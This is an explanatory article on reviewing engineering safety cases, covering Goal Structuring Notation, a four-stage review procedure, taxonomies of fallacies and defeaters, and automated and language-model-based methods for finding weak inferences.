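# Using language models to find fallacies and weak inferences in completed safety cases

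## What a safety case is and how it is reviewed

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies that build aircraft, railway equipment, medical devices and cars write safety cases to persuade a regulator or another approving body that a system can go into service. Checking the reasoning is slow and requires expert readers. Researchers have started to test whether large language models, which are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to written input, can help. A model might detect circular reasoning, claims that go further than their evidence, irrelevant evidence, or missing context in a finished safety case.

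Official definitions of a safety case are similar. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for one application in one environment. These limits matter because a machine that is safe behind a guard in a factory may be dangerous in a school workshop. No machine is free of risk, so "acceptably safe" means the remaining risk is tolerable. The wider term "assurance case" covers arguments of the same form about other properties, such as security or reliability.

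A safety case needs both evidence and an argument. Holloway says in *Safety Case Notations* that an argument without evidence should convince nobody, and that if the argument is missing, readers have to guess what the test reports are meant to show.

### One fragment, as a diagram and as text

Many authors draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, defines its rules. Below is one branch of the standard's worked example about a factory press, with the wording slightly shortened and one assumption (A1) added from another example in the same document.

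```
[G1: Press is acceptably safe to         --▷ (C1: Press design)
     operate within CCC Whatford Plant]  --▷ (C2: Press operation)
   |                                     --▷ (C3: CCC Whatford Plant)
   ▼
/S1: Argument by addressing all          --▷ (C4: All identified operating hazards)
     identified operating hazards/       --▷ (A1: All credible hazards
   |                                              have been identified)
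   ▼
[G3: Hazard "operator hands trapped by
     drive machinery" is sufficiently mitigated]
   |                              |
   ▼                              ▼
[G8: Motor, clutch and belts    [G9: Press halts safely if
     are inside a safety cage]       someone tampers with the cage] ◇
   |
   ▼
[G10: Press design provides adequate protection]
   |
   ▼
((Sn11: Inspection report))

▼ supported by     ▷ in context of     ◇ not yet developed
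```

The same fragment in structured prose, the labelled and indented text that a language model can process, looks like this:

```
Goal G1: Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant
  In context of C1: Press design
  In context of C2: Press operation
  In context of C3: CCC Whatford Plant
  Supported by strategy S1: Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards
    In context of C4: All identified operating hazards
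    In context of assumption A1: All credible hazards have been identified
    Supported by goal G3: Hazard "operator hands trapped by drive machinery"
                          is sufficiently mitigated
      Supported by goal G8: Motor, clutch and belts are inside a safety cage
        Supported by goal G10: Press design provides adequate protection
          Supported by solution Sn11: Inspection report
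      Supported by goal G9: Press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage
                            (not yet developed)
```

A goal (G), drawn in GSN as a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy (S), drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the goals below it are meant to establish the goal above. A solution (Sn), drawn as a circle, is a reference to a piece of evidence, such as the inspection report, which is kept in a separate file. Context (C) specifies what the words refer to. An assumption (A) is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. The sixth element, the justification (J), does not appear in this fragment. It explains why the author considers a claim or strategy acceptable, for instance because an industry standard permits the approach.

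Two kinds of link join these elements. "Supported by" links run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and "in context of" links run sideways to context, assumptions and justifications. Context and assumptions apply to the element they are attached to and everything beneath it, while a justification applies only to its own element. Anyone checking whether the inspection report supports G10 therefore has to apply C1 and C3 from the top of the argument and confirm that the report concerns this design of press in this plant.

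Together, the links from G3 to G8 and G9 mean that if G8 and G9 are both true, G3 is established. This move from support to claim is an inference step, and a reviewer of the reasoning has to judge whether it is sound. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that drawing the arrow does not prove that the inference holds. The diagram also doesn't include a way to work out how much confidence the top claim deserves. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) are trying to provide one in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, the international standard on what an assurance case must contain, requires claims, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but it doesn't set a standard for their quality, so a compliant case can still contain weak inferences.

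The text version can carry the same argument, with one awkwardness. In GSN one element may support several others, and an indented list has to repeat it or refer back to it. Holloway wrote out a single safety argument in five text notations and had to do exactly this with a list of hazards. (Holloway's name for the labelled, indented layout was "argument outline"; "structured prose" in that paper means full sentences that announce their claims and evidence.)

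### Who reviews a case, and what gets in the way

A review normally has two sides, which Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues call the proposing party and the assessing party in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. The proposing party, usually the system's engineers, defends the case, and the assessing party, such as an independent safety assessor acting for the certification authority, attacks it. The developer reviews the case first. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends choosing reviewers who kept some distance from writing it, or who can take the approver's position and ask what they would find unconvincing. The assessor or regulator then decides whether to accept the case. Reviews during development are also worthwhile because a broken argument costs less to repair early, but an authority will often say only that it sees no serious flaw so far.

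The developer's staff know the system well, but they want the case to succeed, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) warns about the tendency to look only for support. The outside assessor has less at stake but also knows less about the system. The case's authors forget this, skipping steps that seem obvious to them and using terms that only their colleagues understand. The assessor then cannot easily tell a gap in the reasoning from something everyone at the company takes for granted.

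Long safety cases are even harder to review. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites the safety case for an air traffic control system, which can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. The argument may be scattered over many chapters, and the reviewer has to dig it out before judging it, which people in the field call "industrial archaeology". This is also why reviews drift towards presentation. A reviewer who cannot find the argument can only ask the author to set it out more clearly, so there may be several rounds of comments on layout, wording and cross-references before anyone challenges an inference step.

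### The four-stage review

The GSN standard contains a four-stage review procedure that Tim Kelly, one of the main developers of the notation, published in 2007. The stages are in order of both necessity and difficulty. If a case fails at one stage, there may be little point in continuing, because the problem will affect the later stages.

In **argument comprehension**, the reviewer works out what the argument is by identifying its claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. With a GSN diagram this takes little effort. The reviewer largely checks that each box contains the kind of content its shape indicates, for example that a strategy describes a line of argument and does not include a claim. With hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, the reviewer has to reconstruct the argument from the text, as just described, which may well take longer than any other step. The ranking by difficulty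 fits a case that is already in GSN.

To check **well-formedness**, the reviewer examines whether the pieces connect properly, looking for unsupported claims, evidence with no clear role, stray fragments, and circular arguments, in which a premise depends on the conclusion. In the press fragment, the reviewer would flag G9, since nothing supports it yet. This check is harder than comprehension because the reviewer has to follow links across the whole structure instead of reading one element at a time. It still requires little knowledge of presses, and software can do part of it.

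An argument has **expressive sufficiency** when its author has explained enough for a reader to follow it. Suppose the press argument went straight from G1, the press is safe, to G8, there is a cage around the belts. The links would be in order, but a reader could not see why a cage makes the whole press safe. Adding S1 and G3 between them fills the gap. Because counting links will not reveal such a problem, the reviewer has to understand what the sentences mean and notice what is missing, whether that is a step in the reasoning or the definition of a term.

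In **argument criticism and defeat**, the reviewer judges whether the premises together support the conclusion strongly enough. Safety arguments are almost always inductive, meaning their premises make the conclusion more or less probable but never certain. The reviewer must therefore decide how much support is enough, which requires knowledge of the system and its industry. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists six things to consider.

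| Attribute | What the reviewer asks | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support reach the whole claim? | A claim about all hazards rests on evidence about some of them |
| Dependency | Are separate strands of support really independent? | Two analyses start from the same faulty model of the system |
| Definition | Are the limits on the claim too tight or too loose? | The system is safe, but only on Tuesdays |
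| Directness | Does the support address the claim itself? | Records of a careful development process back a claim about the product |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern the right thing? | Tests of an old software version back a claim about the new one |
| Robustness | Would the claim survive a small change in the evidence? | The system only just meets its target |

The group advises reviewers to name the specific shortcoming, because an author can act on "lack of coverage" much more easily than on "insufficient argument".

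"Defeat" in the name of this stage refers to defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference step. One kind, a rebuttal, contradicts a claim. For example, the case states that a certain failure has never happened, and the reviewer produces an incident report describing one. Another kind, an undercutting defeater, does not dispute the premises but challenges the step from them to the conclusion. The standard's example is the argument that a driver doing 80 miles an hour must be breaking the speed limit, which is undercut if the road is private. In theory, a reviewer can always think of another undercutting defeater for an inductive argument, so reviewers also need to judge when to stop.

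After these stages, the standard adds an audit of the evidence, which even a close reading of the argument cannot replace. The reviewer opens the documents the case cites, checks that they exist and support the claims, and considers whether competent people produced them.

### What the text of an argument can reveal

Four kinds of problem are easy to run together, and the press fragment helps to separate them.

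A fallacy is a recognized pattern of faulty reasoning. For example, if the author supported G10, the claim about whether the design is adequate, by stating that the press is safe to operate, the argument would assume its own conclusion. One taxonomy written for safety arguments lists 33 such patterns.

In a weak inference, the premises are relevant to the claim but do not fully support it. For example, a cage around the belts helps prevent trapped hands, but it is not sufficient if fitters remove it for maintenance while the motor can still start. An inference can be weak even when every premise is true, so Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, have the assessor ask first whether the premises are acceptable and then, separately, whether the reasoning is.

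Fallacies and weak inferences overlap. Yuan and colleagues use the logician T. Edward Damer's definition, under which an argument is a fallacy if it breaks any of five rules. It must be well formed, its premises must be relevant, acceptable and sufficient, and it must answer the criticisms one would expect. By that definition every weak inference is a fallacy. For review, it is more useful to limit "fallacy" to known patterns of bad reasoning, because a reviewer can search for those but can find other weak inferences only by judging how well the support given for each claim backs it.

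Reviewers can find some missing evidence just by reading the safety case. For example, they can see that G9 has nothing under it. But they can't tell from the text whether the developer tested the cage and left out the result, or whether similar presses have a record of accidents. To suspect omissions like these, a reviewer has to know what evidence a press like this would ordinarily have.

The text alone does not show which premises are false. If the inspector examined the wrong machine, or somebody has since removed the cage, the wording of G8 and G10 is the same. At most, two statements may contradict each other, but a reader still cannot tell which one is false. A language model that receives only the structured prose is in the same position as a reviewer who never opens the inspection report.

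### Counting right and wrong findings

A prompt is the written input a person gives to a language model. In a safety case review, the prompt contains instructions and the case itself. Yu and colleagues built theirs around the four stages above. The model outputs a set of findings, each a single criticism of one place in the case.

Suppose a safety case has 10 flaws and a model produces 8 findings, 6 of which correctly identify a different flaw each. Precision is the share of findings that are correct, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of flaws that the model found, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The other 2 findings are false alarms, meaning they are wrong, irrelevant or too vague to act on. The 4 flaws that the model missed remain in the case unnoticed.

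A model can have high recall but low precision. If it objects to every inference step, it will find most of the real flaws but also raise many false alarms, and it can keep objecting indefinitely because another undercutting defeater is always available. Recall is also harder to measure than precision. An expert can estimate precision by checking the 8 findings one at a time. Calculating recall requires knowing about all 10 flaws, including the 4 that the model missed, and nobody has such a list for a real 500-page safety case.

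## The flaws found in real safety cases, and how far human reviewers agree

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) describes how two reviewers separately read the arguments in three real safety cases, listed the faulty reasoning they noticed, and then compared their partial lists. The team, from the University of Virginia and NASA, had earlier analysed accidents in which safety-critical systems failed, including a low-altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major airline accident. They suspected that fallacies were common in the safety arguments for such systems.

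### How the study worked

The team searched for public safety arguments and found eight, from fields such as rail, cars, nuclear engineering and air traffic management. They chose three that non-experts could follow. Two of these were preliminary documents from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. A sample this small, chosen for readability, can show that fallacies occur in real safety cases but not how common they are across the industry.

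Both reviewers co-wrote the paper and had at least a basic knowledge of fallacies from philosophy. Each highlighted any passage whose reasoning he thought was faulty and wrote a short note on the problem. They then pooled their notes, agreed which ones described real fallacies, and labelled those with names from Damer's textbook. They judged only the form of the arguments, so a fallacy on their list does not mean that the system is unsafe.

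| Safety case and type of fallacy | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reduced vertical separation (9 pages of GSN)** | **15** | **18** | **29** |
| Using the wrong reasons | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Hasty inductive generalization | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fallacious use of language | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Omission of key evidence | 0 | 1 | 1 |
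| **Opalinus Clay (22 pages of bulleted text)** | **3** | **0** | **2** |
| Omission of key evidence | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Arguing from ignorance | 1 | 0 | 0 (withdrawn) |
| **Whole airspace (2 pages of GSN)** | **10** | **8** | **14** |
| Fallacious use of language | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Red herring | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Omission of key evidence | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The combined column counts a fallacy once if both reviewers found it.

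### What the reviewers found

The first safety case covered a plan to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft so that more aircraft could use the same airspace. About two thirds of the fallacies in it were failures of relevance, in which the support had no bearing on the claim.

In the branch about training flight crews, for example, the claim that "there is sufficient direct evidence of [flight crew] training design validity" rests on four premises. Only one concerns whether the design is valid. The other three state that various aspects of the training programme have a specification, but a programme can have a very detailed specification and still teach crews the wrong things. The mismatch is easy to overlook because all four premises are about crew training.

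The whole-airspace study explored how to argue that European airspace would stay as safe under one air traffic organization as under the existing patchwork of national ones. It contained two arguments for the same top claim, "the airspace is safe". One went through the geographic areas one at a time, and the other relied on rules for the whole airspace. Neither covered interactions between areas, such as a controller handing an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. Even if every region followed its own rules, the airspace as a whole could still break them. Inferring that a whole has some property because its parts do is called the fallacy of composition. It is hard to spot in the diagram because the flaw is a missing goal, and an argument over regions has the same shape as the press argument over hazards.

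Both reviewers thought the Opalinus Clay case, for a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation, was the most convincing of the three. It argues that the clay will stay stable enough for at least ten million years. Greenwell and colleagues still describe several weak points. A panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the text does not list the scenarios the panel rejected or give its reasons. The text also describes the treatment of uncertainty as conservative without offering evidence. Another passage assumes that future people who disturb the site will have roughly today's technology, an assumption the team conceded would be hard to avoid.

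### How far the reviewers agreed

The two reviewers eventually agreed on 45 fallacies across the three cases. The tallies imply that both had independently flagged only 8 of these (18%), and that only one reviewer had flagged each of the other 37. Greenwell and colleagues had brought in a second reviewer to get a fuller list, not to measure consistency, but they called the disparity significant and offered three reasons for it.

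One reason is that the reviewers recorded repeated flaws differently. In the vertical separation case, 15 of the 16 instances of "using the wrong reasons" were the same inference, repeated throughout the argument. Reviewer B flagged it every time, while reviewer A flagged it a few times and then ignored it. If this inference counts only once, the total for that case drops from 29 to 15. Reviewer A, who had fewer findings in the published tally, then has 12 to reviewer B's 4. Agreement hardly changes, with both reviewers finding 5 of 31 distinct flaws (16%) across all three cases. Any comparison between a language model and a human reviewer needs a rule for repeated flaws before counting starts, because the choice of rule can reverse the ranking.

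Another reason is that the reviewers had trouble agreeing on which wording was ambiguous. In the vertical separation case, each flagged two passages, and they had none in common. They agreed more on the whole-airspace case, where reviewer A's two passages were among reviewer B's six. Whether a phrase seems ambiguous depends partly on what the reader already knows, so even very careful reviewers would probably still have some disagreements.

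The third reason is experience. Reviewer A found a greater variety of fallacies, which Greenwell and colleagues thought might reflect A's stronger background in logic and argumentation. That is plausible, but with only two reviewers, the study cannot separate the effect of training from that of temperament or how closely each person read. Reviewer B, however, found more of the ambiguous language.

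The reviewers disagreed much less once they had talked. The tallies record only one withdrawn finding, which suggests that each had missed most of the other's points but accepted them when he saw them. This is encouraging for tools that suggest possible flaws to a human reviewer. It is weak evidence, though, because the two were colleagues working towards a shared list, and the paper does not report how many notes they discarded before they drew up the tallies. The agreed list may also be incomplete, since their findings overlapped so little that a third reader could well have added more.

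The withdrawn finding was a case of "arguing from ignorance", supporting a claim by pointing out that nobody has shown it to be false. Greenwell and colleagues later specified that an argument does not commit this fallacy if it cites a sufficiently thorough search for contrary evidence that found none. For example, if the press argument made assumption A1, that all credible hazards have been identified, into a claim, supporting it with "we know of no other hazards" would be fallacious, but supporting it with a systematic hazard study might not be. A reviewer has to judge how thorough the search was, and competent reviewers can disagree about that.

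### The taxonomy of 33 fallacies

The team then built a list of fallacies for safety engineers who have no training in logic. They started from five general collections by Damer, Curtis, Dowden, Pirie and Govier, which define between 32 and 107 fallacies each. The collections have 339 entries in total, many of them duplicates. The team removed fallacies they did not expect in safety arguments and merged those that were nearly the same, which left 33 in eight groups.

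| Group | What goes wrong | Fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The claim reappears as its own support, or a definition makes it trivially true | Circular argument; circular definition |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material distracts from weak support | Irrelevant premise; verbose argument |
| Fallacious appeals | The support is an irrelevant authority, idea or comparison | Appeal to common practice; appeal to improper or anonymous authority; appeal to money; appeal to novelty; association fallacy; genetic fallacy |
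| Mathematical fallacies | The author misuses probability or statistics | Faith in probability; gambler's fallacy; insufficient sample size; pseudo-precision; unrepresentative sample |
| Unsupported assertions | A claim has no evidence | Arguing from ignorance; unjustified comparison; unjustified distinction |
| Anecdotal arguments | The claim holds in some circumstances, but nothing shows that it holds generally | False dichotomy; correlation implies causation; destroying the rule; destroying the exception; damning the alternatives |
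| Omission of key evidence | An otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs | Omission of key evidence; fallacious composition; fallacious division; ignoring available counter-evidence; oversimplification |
| Linguistic fallacies | The wording misleads | Ambiguity; equivocation; suppressed quantification; vacuous explanation; vagueness |

The team had first tried Damer's three categories of relevance, acceptability (whether the inference is inherently faulty) and sufficiency. These did not match the kinds of argument in a safety case, and a reviewer had to know what was wrong with an argument before knowing which category to consult. They could also imply conflicting repairs. An author should remove an irrelevant premise but add support where it is insufficient, so an inference in both categories left the author unsure what to do. The eight groups mostly follow the type of argument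 instead. A reviewer who sees statistics checks the mathematical fallacies, and one who sees a reference to a regulator or an industry standard checks the fallacious appeals.

Circular reasoning is the only one of the four flaws considered here that has its own group, which covers circular definitions as well as circular arguments. For example, an engineer might define "safe" as "compliant with our design rules" and then cite compliance to prove safety. The argument would be empty even if no box in the diagram linked back to an earlier one.

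Irrelevant evidence belongs mainly under diversionary arguments and fallacious appeals. The flight-training premises are a natural fit for "irrelevant premise".

Unsupported generalizations fall into several groups. Drawing a conclusion from too few tests is a mathematical fallacy, making a claim that holds only in some circumstances is an anecdotal argument, and inferring that an airspace is safe because each of its regions is safe is an omission of key evidence. The differences matter to whoever repairs the argument, because the repair might be more tests, a narrower claim or an analysis of how the regions interact.

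There is no entry for missing context. If an argument does not specify which version of a machine it covers, the closest labels are ambiguity and vagueness. If the evidence comes from a model that nobody has shown to match the real system, the label is oversimplification. The gap may exist because the general collections cover arguments of every kind, and arguments in general have no counterpart to GSN's context boxes.

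### What the team left out

The list of 33 fallacies omits hasty inductive generalization, although reviewer A had found four instances in the vertical separation case. Damer's term covers any argument that offers too little evidence for its claim, and the team decided that this definition was broad enough to include most of the other fallacies. Leaving it out makes the remaining labels more informative, but a reviewer who searches only for the listed fallacies may miss a claim that goes beyond its evidence in a way no narrower label describes. The team also dropped "drawing the wrong conclusion", of which reviewer A had found three instances. The two omitted labels account for 7 of the 45 agreed findings.

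Other exclusions rested on assumptions about how engineers write:

- **Emotional appeals and deliberate deception.** The team assumed that safety arguments contain neither, which removed scare tactics, personal attacks and straw men.
- **Errors of formal logic.** These occur in deductive arguments, which an author can write in a formal language and check by machine.
- **Most causal fallacies.** Safety arguments rarely try to prove that one event caused another. The team kept "correlation implies causation" as an exception.
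- **Fallacies of refutation.** Safety cases seldom contained refutations. They can now, because notations such as eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence by raising doubts and removing them, include objections in the case itself.

The team also excluded wishful thinking, reasoning that nobody would openly argue that a system is safe because they want it to be. But such an attitude can shape a whole safety case without appearing in any sentence that a reviewer could flag. After a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the investigation found that a general assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined its safety case (cited in Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*).

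Greenwell and colleagues did not consider their taxonomy exhaustive and designed it so that others could add to it. They planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to find out whether it made reviewers more accurate, but the 2006 paper has no results from these trials. The paper gives evidence that many of the categories are relevant, but does not show whether reviewers who use them find more flaws.

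### Later classifications

Later researchers placed fallacies within a wider range of reasons to doubt a safety case. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *A PRISMA-driven systematic mapping study on system assurance weakeners*, reviewed 39 studies published between 2012 and 2023. They use "assurance weakener" for both fallacies and gaps in knowledge, and Khakzad Shahandashti keeps the same scheme in the 2024 thesis. It has four categories:

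- **Aleatory uncertainty** comes from chance, such as the possibility that someone miscalculates a dose of medicine.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from incomplete knowledge, such as inputs that the designers did not anticipate.
- **Ontological uncertainty** is complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system or its surroundings. Designers cannot rule it out for an autonomous machine in an open environment.
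- **Argument uncertainty** covers faulty reasoning, including the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues listed.

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues classify uncertainty in an argument by the part being challenged. They list rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters, the last of which cast doubt on the evidence or another premise. A finding is easier to act on if it gives both the type of defeater, which shows where the problem is, and the type of fallacy.

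In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) worked from published examples of defeaters, gathering six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Two of them independently sorted the defeaters into themes, and the team arrived at seven categories, which they illustrate with drones.

| Category | Source of the doubt | Example |
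|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning | The battery will not fail if it works correctly |
| Contextual | Operating conditions, faults and human error | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
| Evidence validity | The quality of tests and data | Tests of the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | Missing, wrong or unclear safety requirements | The diagnostics do not check the communications system |
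| Structural | The system's design | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | Deliberate interference | Someone jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Chance and gaps in knowledge | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector |

Only one of the seven categories is about reasoning itself. The others depend heavily on facts about the drone and its surroundings, so a reviewer who knows logic but not drones would struggle to think of many of the flaws in them. The contextual category also covers some of the missing context that the 33 fallacies leave out, such as an unstated limit on wind speed. As with the fallacy taxonomy, nobody had yet tested whether the categories help reviewers. Gohar and colleagues tried them on one new drone case and left user studies for later.

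Researchers use some of these labels differently. Gohar and colleagues keep the older grouping into relevance, acceptability and sufficiency from a 2005 technical report by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, which has the same title as the 2006 paper. They also keep hasty inductive generalization, such as predicting that a battery will last eight minutes after watching two one-minute flights. Their example of the gambler's fallacy is a claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. The term normally means the belief that past results change the odds of independent chance events, as when a gambler expects red after a run of black. A hundred good flights are real evidence about a drone, though perhaps not enough, so another reviewer might choose "insufficient sample size". Descriptions of epistemic uncertainty also differ, with Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues using "unknown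 unknowns" and Gohar and colleagues using "known unknowns". Comparing only the labels can therefore make two reviewers appear to disagree when they object to the same step for the same reason.

Labelling a criticism also doesn't help if the criticism has no content. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Defeater Cards* that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which would fit any claim about any machine. They propose a standard form for each defeater, with fields for the part of the argument it affects, the reason for the doubt, the conditions in which it applies and what the developer has done about it. One of their examples challenges the claim that a drone reliably detects nearby hazards. The reason given is that the drone's sensors can disagree when something partly blocks their view, so the system switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring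 it. The form also has space for the reviewers' expertise and any disagreement between them, so a later reader could see whether a finding came from a logician or a drone engineer, and whether a colleague had disputed it.

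## Automatic checks that do not use a language model

Ordinary software can already find some flaws in a safety case. The simplest checks examine only the boxes and links of the diagram. More complex checks are meant to cover the meaning of the sentences, and most of them need someone to rewrite the case in a form that a program can process.

### Syntax

GSN allows only certain links between elements. In the rules that Yuan and colleagues list, other goals, strategies or solutions may support a goal, but only goals may support a strategy. Context, assumptions and justifications attach to goals and strategies. A program can check every link against these rules without processing the wording. The altered press fragment below contains four kinds of error that such a program would find.

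```
Goal G3: Hazard "operator hands trapped by drive machinery"
         is sufficiently mitigated
  Supported by strategy S2: Argument by physical guarding
    Supported by solution Sn11: Inspection report       <-- illegal link
  Supported by goal G8: Motor, clutch and belts are inside a safety cage
    Supported by goal G10: Press design provides adequate protection
      Supported by goal G3                              <-- loop
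  Supported by goal G8: Press halts safely if someone
                        tampers with the cage           <-- duplicate label,

no support
```

The program finds the loop by starting at a box, following the "supported by" links downwards and reporting any path that returns to a box it has already passed. It finds unsupported claims by listing the goals with nothing beneath them. The author had marked G9 as undeveloped in the original fragment, so the program could also separate declared gaps from forgotten ones. Duplicate labels matter because a reference to "G8" elsewhere in the case could mean either claim. Yu and colleagues included this check in their language model prompts, although a few lines of ordinary code can do it without error.

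A checker's results depend on its rules being correct. *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon's survey of attempts to put safety arguments into formal logic, points out that one published version of the GSN rules prohibits a goal from supporting another goal, although GSN allows this. A checker built on that version would raise three false alarms on the original press fragment, at the links from G3 to G8, G3 to G9 and G8 to G10.

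Some tools already check syntax. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (Denney and Pai, 2017) describes one, AdvoCATE, which also helps engineers assemble arguments. It is unclear how much such checks improve real safety cases. Graydon knew of no evidence that authors often make syntax errors when they fill in standard argument templates, or that a simple manual review would miss the errors they do make.

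A loop check also catches only the most obvious circular arguments. Suppose the author supports G10 with a new box, G11, that reads "nobody using the press is in danger". This restates the top claim, that the press is safe, but G11 is a separate box, so the diagram contains no loop.

### Rewriting each box in logic

To catch the reworded version, a program must treat two sentences with the same meaning as the same claim. Yuan and colleagues propose replacing the sentence in each box with a predicate, a statement built from a fixed vocabulary. For instance, "System x is safe" becomes `isSafe(system(x))`. To build their vocabulary, they read the EUROCONTROL whole-airspace study, one of the three safety cases that Greenwell and colleagues had reviewed, and counted the terms that came up most often, such as "hazards", "probability" and "process".

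Each fallacy then becomes a pattern that a program can search for. In the three patterns below, ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "therefore".

```
Circular argument
  isSafe(system(x)) ⇒ meetStandard(processOf(system(x)), standard(y))
  meetStandard(processOf(system(x)), standard(y)) ⇒ isSafe(system(x))

Fallacy of composition
  isSafe(hardwareOf(system(x), h1)) ∧ isSafe(hardwareOf(system(x), h2))
    ⇒ isSafe(system(x))
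  Missing premise: isNone(interactionOf(hardwareOf(system(x))))

Faulty analogy
  isAlike(system(x), system(y)) ∧ isSafe(system(y)) ⇒ isSafe(system(x))
  Missing premise: isMinor(differenceOf(system(x), system(y)))
```

In the circular argument, the system is safe because its development process meets a standard, and the process meets the standard because the system is safe. The program traces the chain of support and looks for a predicate that reappears among the claims supporting it. It would now catch G11, if whoever translated the case had turned both "safe" and "nobody is in danger" into `isSafe`.

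To detect the fallacy of composition, the program looks for a claim about a whole system that rests on claims about its parts, and reports a fallacy if it finds no premise about how the parts interact. Yuan and colleagues require the premise that the parts do not interact at all, which most systems cannot satisfy. The program would therefore flag a good argument about a whole airspace that shows handovers between regions are safe, but pass a bad argument whose author merely asserted that the parts do not interact.

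A faulty analogy assumes that a new system is safe because a similar one was. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 may have involved this mistake. The pattern requires a further premise, that the differences between the two systems are minor. Here too, the program can confirm that the premise is present but cannot test whether it is true.

The paper also covers appeals to an improper authority, which a program would detect by looking up each cited standard in a database of the fields it applies to. Another check is for one form of unsupported generalization, such as inferring that a system is safe in all conditions because it is safe in the rain. The reverse inference, from safe in all conditions to safe in the rain, is valid.

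Yuan and colleagues added fallacy detection to DiaSAR, a program in which the proposing and assessing parties exchange criticisms and replies. They report no precision or recall and acknowledge that evaluation "has not been adequately addressed". They suggest running the method on the safety cases that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed, to see whether it finds the same fallacies. The vocabulary came from one of those cases, so that case would be an unusually easy test.

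The tallies from that earlier review also suggest how much the patterns might miss. The two human reviewers agreed on 45 fallacies, and 33 of these belong to ten types that Yuan and colleagues leave for future work, including "using the wrong reasons", omission of key evidence and hasty inductive generalization. Another 10 were fallacious uses of language. The method makes the translator choose one meaning for each word, so the program has none of these to detect. That leaves 2 for the patterns above, both fallacies of composition.

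Later work uses more powerful logic. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) observe that most existing tools check structure automatically but cannot fully assess whether an argument makes sense. Their tool uses answer set programming, in which a program works out which conclusions are compatible with a set of rules and exceptions. The tool can test, for example, whether the claims in a case are consistent with one another, and it can handle defeaters, which the simpler patterns cannot express.

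### Comparing evidence with a list of requirements

A program can find missing evidence in a process-based argument by working from a list of what the case should contain. This kind of argument claims that the developers followed the process that an industry standard requires, with suitable staff, tools and documents. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, check for missing evidence before anyone writes the argument.

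Engineers enter the planned process into modelling software as phases, activities and tasks, with the people and documents that each task needs. They enter the requirements separately. For each element in the process model, the program compares the recorded evidence with the requirements entered under the same name. It lists whatever is missing and recommends additions. The engineers add the evidence or give a reason for leaving it out, and the program generates the safety argument from the corrected model.

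The worked example is software that controls a satellite's orientation and orbit. The program checked the qualifications of staff in five roles and found the entries for three roles complete. The control engineer's entry lacked a university degree and experience with Linux and two other software packages. The development team leader's entry had no evidence of skills.

Ul Muram and colleagues describe the generated arguments as free from this fallacy, but the program cannot report a necessary skill missing if its list of required items omits that skill. The space standard they used does not say what skills each role needs, so they took the architect's from a railway standard and the others from industry requirements. The published procedure also tests whether the required item and the recorded item are equal, so a difference in wording could cause a false alarm. The paper contains only this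 example and no measurement of accuracy. Even a complete record of the process would not show that the satellite software itself is safe, which is the problem of directness in the GSN standard's list.

ATTEST, which Ul Muram and Javed published in 2023, applies natural language processing to the text of a finished case. Yu and colleagues describe its four stages as preparing the text, matching patterns in it, analysing the information found, and updating the case. They give no accuracy figures for ATTEST, but they say the few automatic review methods, including ATTEST, are limited by the tools they depend on and by rigid rules about how a case must be represented.

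### Predicting which boxes belong together

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) treats a safety case as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, where each point holds the text of one box. BERT, an early language model that does not write text, converts each box's text into a list of numbers. A graph neural network, which learns from example graphs instead of following hand-written rules, combines each box's numbers with those of its neighbours and estimates how likely it is that one box should support another.

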